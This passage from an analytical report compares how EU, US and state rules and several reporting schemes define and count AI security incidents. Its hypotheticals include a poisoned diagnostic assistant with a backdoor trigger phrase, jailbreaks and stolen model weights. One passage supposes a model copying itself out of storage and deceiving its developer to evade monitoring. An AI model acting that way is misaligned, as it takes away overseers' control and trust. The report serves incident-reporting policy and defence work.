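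The same event, such as a high-risk AI system failing and disrupting a power grid, can require reports under both NIS2 and the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a disruption severe enough to be reported under NIS2 is also a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible and was caused by an incident or malfunction of the AI system. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) adds a possible third report, under the EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities. It notes that the AI Act focuses on whether AI caused the failure, while the other two laws focus on whether an essential service stopped working. Article 73 of the AI Act reduces the duplication for some high-risk systems. According to the text that ETSI reprints, a provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law reports only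 infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The bulk of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties in its Article 14 started on 11 September 2026, as the European Union's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) sets out. Manufacturers must report two things:

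- **Actively exploited vulnerabilities.** There must be reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without its owner's permission.
- **Severe incidents that affect the product's security.** It is enough that the incident *could* weaken the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or could lead to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems.

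Both require an early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available, and the one on an incident is due a month after the notification.

This law comes closest to the separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents that Bieringer and colleagues propose. Manufacturers don't have to report a red team's finding, because the testers have permission and aren't malicious. They also don't have to report a flaw like EchoLeak if nobody has exploited it, although anyone may report it voluntarily. The manufacturer's duty to report begins when an attacker first exploits the flaw, even without proof that the attack hurt anyone.

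### A US bill based on increased risk

In the United States, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have gone furthest towards counting potential events. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the bill in May 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It defined an AI security incident as an event that increases the risk that an AI system will operate in a way that lets a third party extract information about its behaviour or characteristics. An event would also have counted if it increased a third party's ability to manipulate an AI system to subvert the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one.

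Under this definition, an AI security incident does not require a breach or any harm. Publishing a new jailbreak that works on a popular chatbot is an incident, because it makes the chatbot easier to manipulate. A conference talk about a better way to steal models probably is too. The bill separately defined an AI security *vulnerability* as a weakness that a third party could exploit, but incidents and vulnerabilities would have been hard to distinguish in practice, since discovering almost any vulnerability increases someone's ability to exploit it.

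The broad definition would have caused fewer problems than in a mandatory scheme, because the bill provided for a database of voluntary reports, and nobody would have broken the law by failing to report a conference talk. The bill also defined AI *safety* incidents separately, by an increased risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Unlike the combined definition, it therefore treated security and harm separately.

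### The rules compared

| Rule | Security breach required? | Actual harm required? | Do potential events count? | Deadline for first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Yes, and usually serious | No | 2, 10 or 15 days | Formally applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Only for the five-day category | Yes, except probably for serious breaches | Only as supporting data on near misses | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the underlying duty |
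| California, SB 53 | Only for incidents involving weights | Yes, except for deception by a model | Only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| NIS2 Directive | Yes | No | Potential damage counts; near misses are voluntary | 24 hours | In force through national laws |
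| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, or an event that could weaken a product's security | No | Potential effects count for severe incidents; unexploited flaws are voluntary | 24 hours | Reporting duties in force since 11 September 2026 |
| Secure AI Act (US bill) | No | No | Yes, if risk increases | None | Lapsed |
| Combined definition, 2026 wording | Yes | Yes, but it can be minor | No | None | Not a law |

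### One theft under every rule

Suppose on 1 December 2026 a developer in San Francisco finds that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest frontier model. The intruder got in through a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program the developer bought from another company. The developer sells access to the model in the EU and New York, has signed the EU code and also runs a cloud service. It still has its own copy of the weights, its products work normally, and nobody has been hurt.

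**Article 73 of the EU AI Act** doesn't require a report of the theft, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Even if they did, the theft would probably not qualify. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and copying the weights doesn't change how the system performs. Under the guidance, the theft also isn't serious harm to property, because the developer can still use the weights for their intended purpose.

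On the broader reading of the EU code of practice, the developer must report to the AI Office by 6 December, the five-day limit for exfiltration of weights. If the developer hadn't signed the code, it would have only the general duty in Article 55 and could reasonably argue that no serious incident had occurred.

**California** requires no report because the theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury. If someone used the stolen model in March 2027 to sabotage a water plant and people fell ill, the developer would have 15 days to report it after discovering that the theft had led to the injuries. The developer might never discover this, since it can't see what other people do with a stolen copy.

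The answer could change if the model had copied *itself* out of storage, even though the developer would have lost control of the same file either way. If the model deceived the developer to get past monitoring, the fourth kind of critical safety incident might apply even if no one was injured.

**New York: no report.** The Act isn't in force yet, and the result would be the same in January because the definition is California's.

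**Under NIS2, the developer probably has to send an early warning by 2 December and a notification by 4 December.** The intruder compromised the confidentiality of stored data, so this is an incident. NIS2 doesn't list AI developers as a sector, but it does list cloud providers, and this developer runs a cloud service. For cloud providers, an EU implementing regulation treats an incident as significant if it has caused or could cause the exfiltration of trade secrets, which unpublished weights almost certainly are. A developer without a cloud service might not have to report, although selling access to a model over the internet is arguably a cloud service itself.

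Under the **Cyber Resilience Act**, the maker of the file-transfer program must send an early warning within 24 hours of having reliable evidence that an intruder exploited its product. The AI developer would have to report the theft only if it could weaken the security of one of the developer's own products, such as an app that relies on the stolen model. It seems arguable that the theft could do so, because an attacker with the weights can use them to search for inputs that defeat the app's safeguards.

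If the Secure AI Act had passed, the theft of the weights would have counted as an AI security incident on the day it happened, because someone who holds the weights can study them and find better ways to manipulate the original system. Reporting the theft would have been voluntary.

The developer therefore has two reports to send in Europe and none in its home state. The reports it does owe depend on its having signed a voluntary code and on its running a cloud service. An otherwise identical company that had done neither might not have to tell any of these authorities that its most valuable model was in a stranger's hands. (If the intruder also took users' conversations, the EU's data protection law would normally require a report within 72 hours, but that duty arises from the personal data and not from the weights.)

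### Why the combined definition is a poor trigger for reports

No law in the table requires both a breach and a harm for every incident it covers. California's law does require both for stolen weights, which is why the theft does not have to be reported under it.

The combined definition is much less strict than California's, because any financial loss is enough. If a customer cancels a contract over the theft, the developer has suffered a listed harm and the theft becomes an AI security incident. But a cancellation may take weeks. When the European reports are due, on 2, 4 and 6 December, the developer has probably paid only for investigators, and that cost shouldn't count as harm, because the harm condition would then exclude nothing. A legal duty based on the combined definition would therefore begin after the time when a warning would most help other companies that use the same file-transfer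 program.

The deadlines in the table fit this pattern. The two EU cybersecurity laws can require a warning within 24 hours because a company can usually tell that an intruder got in long before it knows what harm the intrusion caused. Most of the deadlines for reporting harm are 10 or 15 days. The two-day deadline for disrupted infrastructure is an exception, but such a disruption is obvious at once, and the Commission's guidance allows a provider to file an initial report before it knows whether the damage is irreversible.

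The best argument for keeping harm as a condition for reporting is that authorities need some filter, as the Commission argues about fundamental rights. If every breach of an AI system were reportable, they would receive a report of each leaked system prompt. A filter can work without requiring actual harm, as in NIS2, which limits reports to breaches *capable* of causing serious damage. A law could also name assets whose loss must always be reported, as the code does with model weights. There are few frontier models, so reports of their theft are unlikely to overwhelm authorities.

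A legislature could apply the combined definition in two stages. A company would file a first report when a breach could cause one of the listed harms, and would state in a later report whether the breach had caused any of them. NIS2 and the EU code already require a series of reports, so the legislature would only need to add a question to the existing procedure. The authority could count the event as an AI security incident once the harm was known.

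Without such a link, official figures will be hard to compare with those based on the combined definition. In the first week of December, the San Francisco developer would have sent two legally required reports about the theft, but could still truthfully say it had had no AI security incidents.

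## Recording incidents and testing whether people classify them alike

Official figures are comparable with a database only if the people who fill in the reports apply the definition in the same way. Bieringer and colleagues have turned their definition into a reporting scheme and tested it on a small scale. The results for the form's fields are encouraging, but they don't show whether people would agree on which events are AI security incidents.

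### Two linked records

The scheme began in 2024 as a single form. It now has a vulnerability record with 17 fields and an incident record with 18. Both start with an ID, the reporter's name and organisation, and a date, though reporters can stay anonymous.

The vulnerability record describes the AI system and its weakness. It has fields for the model's type and version, the intended use, the hardware and, for generative AI, the system prompt. Three supply-chain fields record where the data, weights and code came from. Two more fields identify the attack and record whether it targeted only the model.

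The incident record describes what happened to a particular system. It covers who had access to which components, which safeguards were in place, whether the attacker got round them, and any fail-safe measures, such as handing the decision back to a person. It also contains the intent field. The last fields cover which rules the incident broke, what harm it caused, which of the three security properties it affected, and whether other AI systems might be vulnerable (the "generalisation" field).

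The records link many to many, so one weakness can cause several incidents and one incident can have several weaknesses behind it. Take the clinic whose diagnostic assistant someone poisoned. Suppose the supplier finds that it trained the assistant on public case reports without checking them (V1), and that the assistant could open any patient's record, no matter who was asking (V2). The main entries for V1 and for the clinic's incident, I1, might look like this:

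| Record | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Model | Generative transformer, version 2.1 |
| V1 | Intended use | Suggesting diagnoses to doctors |
| V1 | Supply chain | Data: public case reports, unchecked. Weights: an open model that the supplier trained further. Code: PyTorch 2.4.1 |
| V1 | Attack | Data poisoning, including a backdoor |
| V1 | Incidents caused | I1, I2 |
| I1 | Vulnerabilities | V1, V2 |
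| I1 | Access | Anyone could add cases to the public collection; doctors could query the assistant; only the supplier could reach the weights |
| I1 | Safeguards | A filter for offensive language, which didn't affect the attack |
| I1 | Fail-safe measures | Staff could switch the assistant off, and did so after three weeks |
| I1 | Attacker's intent | Yes: the false cases contained a trigger phrase |
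| I1 | Harm | A patient collapsed after wrong advice; strangers received 41 patients' records; the supplier paid for retraining |
| I1 | Affected property | Integrity and confidentiality |
| I1 | Generalisation | Any model trained on the same case reports may be vulnerable |

I2 is an incident at a second clinic, which uses the same model but never connected it to patients' records. A wrong diagnosis harmed a patient there, so I2 links to V1 but not V2.

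Splitting the form also lets each organisation report what it knows. The supplier can describe its training data and the clinic can describe the patient who collapsed, without either needing the other's information.

Some fields on the vulnerability record seem to be left over from the old single form. One is for the date of the incident, but there is no incident to date if nobody has exploited the flaw. The record also includes the system prompt, although the two clinics might run the same model with different prompts, one of which blocks the attack. It would be better to record the prompt with each incident.

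Bieringer and colleagues suggest using only some of the fields where the full form is too much, but they do not say which should be mandatory. At least the fields for harm and for the affected security property should be mandatory, because without them nobody can check whether an event meets the definition.

### What the experts asked for

Bieringer and colleagues first asked twelve industry experts, who worked in AI red teaming, security or AI governance, what they would want in a reporting scheme. Six wanted it to record the type of model, six the attacker's intent, and three the existing security measures. Only two mentioned the supply chain and two the stage of the system's life cycle. The fields for hardware and the system prompt were each suggested by a single expert.

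So most of the fields didn't come from a consensus among the twelve. The group compared the wishes with one another, with existing databases and with model cards, and four authors then refined the draft over several discussions. This is a reasonable way to find out what might be useful, but it is less informative about what reporters can supply, since an expert who wants to know the exact model version may not be the person who has to look it up.

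In early 2025 the group sent the scheme back to these experts and some new ones. Several promised to try it on incidents inside their own companies, but no significant changes followed. Four of the experts later became co-authors.

### How closely the coders agreed

Two of the authors tried an early version on 16 incidents and then changed some of the questions, sections and explanations. Three of the authors used the improved version to describe five incidents from existing databases. They measured their agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that two coders share by the number of different tags they use between them:

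J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one coder gives an incident 8 tags and another gives it 9, with 7 in common. Together they used 8 + 9 − 7 = 10 different tags, so the index is 7/10, or 0.7. In the test, the index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 across the five incidents, with a mean of 0.71.

Disagreement lowers the index more than it lowers a simple percentage, because when two coders disagree about a field, both tags count in the denominator. If each coder gives exactly one tag per field and they agree on a share *a* of the fields, the index is *a*/(2 − *a*). A score of 0.71 then means they agree on about 83% of the fields.

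Some of that agreement could be luck. Two people who answered ten yes-or-no fields by tossing coins would agree on about five. With five matches, they would share 5 of 15 different tags and score 0.33. For an open field such as the model version, two guesses would hardly ever match. The tags in this test were open, so someone also has to decide whether "lost income" and "financial loss" are the same tag.

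The three coders agreed well, as Bieringer and colleagues say, but they had helped design the form and knew what each field was meant to contain. Two hospital administrators seeing the form for the first time would probably agree less. The coders also worked from the same written descriptions, whereas a supplier and a clinic reporting the same attack would start from different facts. Five incidents are too few to show how the form works for other kinds of attack.

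The coders disagreed most about harm. Bieringer and colleagues attribute this to experience, since two of the three had much less background in the subject than the third, and conclude that coders need guidelines. That is plausible, but Hoffmann and Frase's annotators at CSET had a guide and still found intangible harm difficult. Disagreement about harm matters more than disagreement about most other fields of the record, such as the software library, because harm is one of the two conditions that define an AI security incident.

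The coders also disagreed about whether some incidents could affect other systems.

The group also tested ChatGPT as a coder on incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its agreement with the human coders was around 0.55, which corresponds to agreeing on about 71% of fields under the same simplification. The group recommends using language models only to support human coders, and suggests filling in the system's details automatically from model cards. Newer models may well do better, but no model could match every human coder perfectly while the humans disagree with one another.

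### Agreement on fields and agreement on the label

Two people can fill in nearly identical forms and still disagree about whether an event is an AI security incident. Suppose two coders describe the intruder whose patterned glasses fooled an office's facial recognition lock. They give one tag for each of the incident record's 18 fields and agree on 17. Under harm, one enters "none" and the other enters "financial loss", because the guard spent an hour on the search. Their index is 17/19, or 0.89, which is higher than any score in the test, even though one has recorded a near miss and the other an AI security incident.

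Conversely, two coders might describe half the technical details of the clinic's poisoning differently and still both correctly call it an AI security incident.

The published scores don't test the definition, because all five incidents came from databases, where someone had already decided they were worth recording. A proper test would mix clear incidents with events the definition should exclude, such as the misdiagnosis of Disease B, the ransomware attack that took down a scheduling tool, and EchoLeak before anyone exploited it. Coders who didn't write the definition should say yes or no to each event and, if no, name the condition it fails, before they fill in the other fields.

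The result would also need a correction for chance. Imagine that two coders judge 100 events, each says "yes" to 90, and they give the same answer on 84. That looks like good agreement. But if they had handed out their answers at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 82 events anyway (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved:

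κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the coders agreed barely more often than they would have by guessing. A sample with many borderline cases would make it easier to tell a clear definition from a vague one.

Jailbreaks should be in the sample, because experts classify them differently. NIST puts jailbreaks of generative AI under misuse. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) divides incidents into security (the AI system is the target), misuse (someone causes harm intentionally) and accidents, but treats misuse as a security incident if a hosted model was not supposed to serve the request. Under that rule, a jailbreak of a company's chatbot is a security incident, as it is when the jailbreak is counted as a failure of integrity. A coder who had learned NIST's categories might not reach that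 answer from the definition alone.

### When one incident ends and the next begins

People who agree on every label can still count different numbers of incidents if they divide events differently. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in their own database in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to wrongful accusations of fraud against thousands of families. It is unclear when officials introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family.

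News coverage also affects the choice. If journalists report on a single deepfake in a disinformation campaign, the editors can give it its own entry. Coverage of the campaign as a whole often lacks the details needed to separate the events, in which case the editors record the campaign as one entry.

The editors proposed calling an incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. This keeps the database from filling with duplicates when a translation program makes the same offensive mistake for thousands of users.

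Attacks raise the same problem. Ray is software that runs AI workloads across many computers, and one of its interfaces accepted jobs without checking whether the sender had permission. Security scans missed this because people were still arguing over whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) recounts that unknown attackers used the interface for seven months to steal sensitive information and to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The estimated cost to users was almost $1 billion. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, published all this as one case study, ShadowRay.

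With linked records, the flaw in Ray would get one vulnerability record however often attackers used it, but counting incidents would still require a rule. A workable rule is to count one incident for each AI system that someone compromises, and a new incident only if someone compromises the system again after its operator has regained control. An attacker who enters a company's cluster on thirty nights before the company removes them has caused one incident. If another attacker gets in through the same flaw a month later, that is a second incident.

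The rule can give a vigilant company a higher incident count than a careless one. A company that detects and removes five intruders has five incidents, while one that never notices its intruder has one. The totals also depend on how a supplier delivers its product. If it hosts one chatbot for forty shops, a compromise of that chatbot is one incident, but if each shop runs its own copy and attackers get into all of them, there are forty. A database should therefore publish each incident's duration and the number of organisations affected along with the count.

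The forms need to record dates more carefully. Bieringer and colleagues use one field for a date or an interval. The European Commission's template has separate dates for the start, end and detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end" could mean when someone fixed the system or when the harm stopped. These can be years apart if the attack exposed medical records. Recording both would help, as would marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, which Sidhu and colleagues mention as an option.

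### What the totals count

The AI Incident Database counts incidents and reports separately. In 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 third-party reports, according to Paeth and colleagues. The 6,173 in the title of McGregor's May 2026 talk is a number of reports. The number of incidents was far lower, since the Medicare break-in, which became public four months after the talk, is only Incident 1707.

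Between databases, the differences are much larger. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections in June 2024:

| Collection | What it covers | Entries, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Ethics, security, AI security, offensive use | More than 1,000 |
| Huntr, a platform for reporting software flaws | Conventional security | More than 1,000 |
| AI Incident Database | Ethics, security, AI security, offensive use | 691 |
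| Political deepfakes database | Offensive use | 200 |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Ethics, security, AI security, offensive use | 48 |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | Ethics, security, AI security, offensive use | 36 |
| Anonymous reports collected by Grosse and colleagues | Ethics, security, AI security | 32 |
| MITRE case studies | Ethics, security, AI security, offensive use | 22 |
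| AIRD | AI security | 4 |

A journalist writing that month could have reported more than a thousand AI incidents using the collection in the first row, or four using the one in the last. Scope doesn't fully explain the difference, because five of the collections cover the same four topics and range from 22 entries to over 1,000. The collections also draw on different sources. Grosse and colleagues collected anonymous reports, which can include attacks that a company would never announce.

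By July 2026, the OECD's monitor had more than 16,600 entries and AIRD had more than 2,000. AIRD had grown 500-fold in about two years. Attacks on AI have become more common, but this growth is probably due more to changes in what people submit.

The monitor's total had reached about 19,533 by early December 2026, according to the OECD. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the total comes from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event. Heavy coverage of one attack should therefore add only one entry. But the total includes hazards, some of which have little to do with security failures. One entry from 1 December 2026 is titled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI". This warning is not an AI security incident, because nobody has compromised a system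 and the harm hasn't happened. MITRE's case studies also go beyond the combined definition, because they include realistic red-team exercises.

Even a total with the right scope wouldn't show whether AI systems are getting safer, because it also rises when people use more of them. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies put more of them on the road. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though the total has grown. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares the share of coverage that 14 themes receive, including cyberattacks. This removes the effect of overall growth, but the shares depend on journalists' interest as much as on attackers' behaviour. For AI security, the equivalent of miles driven might be the number of systems in use or queries answered,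 and few companies publish either.

### Sharing incidents through MITRE

Companies may be more willing to report attacks if competitors and customers can't see who was attacked. MITRE opened a website for sharing AI incidents in September 2024, and it removes identifying details from reports before sharing them with a trusted group. Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of that group. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE also kept the number of required fields small to make reporting easier.

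The reports build on STIX 2.1, a format that security teams already use to exchange information about threats. According to Colter and colleagues, useful details include the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how someone detected the incident. Bieringer and colleagues say the scheme is similar to their own, but that theirs covers the intended purpose, the supply chain and existing safeguards in more detail.

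A short confidential form should bring in more reports, but a long form makes each report more useful to outsiders who want to know whether their own systems are at risk. Confidential sharing also leaves the public without an incident count it can check.

MITRE publishes some of what it learns in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the latest phase of the project. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly, and the project has produced its first rapid-response report on an emerging incident. A shared list of techniques could make entries in the "attack" field of Bieringer and colleagues' form easier to compare, because two coders choosing from the same list are more likely to use the same tag.

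### ISO/IEC 25870 and a broader definition

The reporting framework by Perset and colleagues has 29 criteria, and in 2025 the OECD asked the ISO/IEC committee on AI to turn it into an international standard, which will be ISO/IEC 25870. Garris, the standard's project editor, presented the working draft in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* at a NIST workshop in May 2026. The draft had 36 data elements, the largest group of which describes the incident and its harm. The standard's target date is October 2027, and ISO's status page, *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, lists it as under development.

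The ISO/IEC draft is supposed to stay compatible with the OECD's framework, but it defines an AI incident more broadly, as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", with a note that this includes near misses. The intruder in patterned glasses is an incident under the draft but a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and the combined definition excludes the case. The committee could still change the draft before publication. If it doesn't, a company could correctly report the same break-in as an incident on one form and a hazard on another.

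The standard will not specify who must report incidents, which ones they must report, or to whom. Garris describes it as a complement to security schemes such as CVE and ATLAS, so a full account of an attack would probably need a second record.

NIST also plans to separate the two subjects in *AI Incident Management*, with one workstream on cybersecurity incidents, for attacks on AI, and another on misuse and malfunction, which focuses on harm. The clinic's poisoned assistant would belong in both.

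### ETSI's forms and the missing security part

ETSI published two parts of its own specification in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) adopts the OECD's definitions and sets up a directory of places to find reports. Each entry in the directory needs only a version number and the type, name, address and contact details of a resource, such as a database. Anyone can host and copy the directory, so no central body has to approve a new database.

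ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) contains the form, which has 30 fields. Eight are mandatory: the version, a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, the submitter's details, a link to supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The submitter's details include a name and postal address, which may put off people who would report an attack anonymously to Bieringer and colleagues.

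The text shows signs of haste. The list of severity levels contains "incident" twice and omits "disaster", which Part 1 defines. The machine-readable version lacks several commas, so a program would reject it.

For the poisoned assistant, the clinic could use this form to record physical harm, economic harm and a violation of rights, and to note that the cause was in the training data. The form has no field for confidentiality, integrity or availability, the attack technique, access or the safeguards in place. The closest field is an optional list of AI principles that the incident affected, which includes "digital security" and "privacy". The clinic would have to enter everything else as free text, so a search for all poisoning attacks might miss the incident. A post on the OECD's AI website warns that this kind of gap could stop the security community from adopting the framework on which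 ETSI's form is based.

ETSI plans to cover security in Part 3, the "Security Container". In June 2026, the responsible committee's page, *TC SAI*, featured Parts 1 and 2 but not Part 3, and ETSI doesn't seem to have published Part 3 since. Bieringer and colleagues' two records already contain most of what Part 3 needs. It should also have a field for whether the compromise caused the harm, which neither their form nor Part 2 provides. Reporters can already mark a near miss as a "hazard" in Part 2's severity field, but that level also covers flaws that nobody has exploited, so Part 3 should separate the two.
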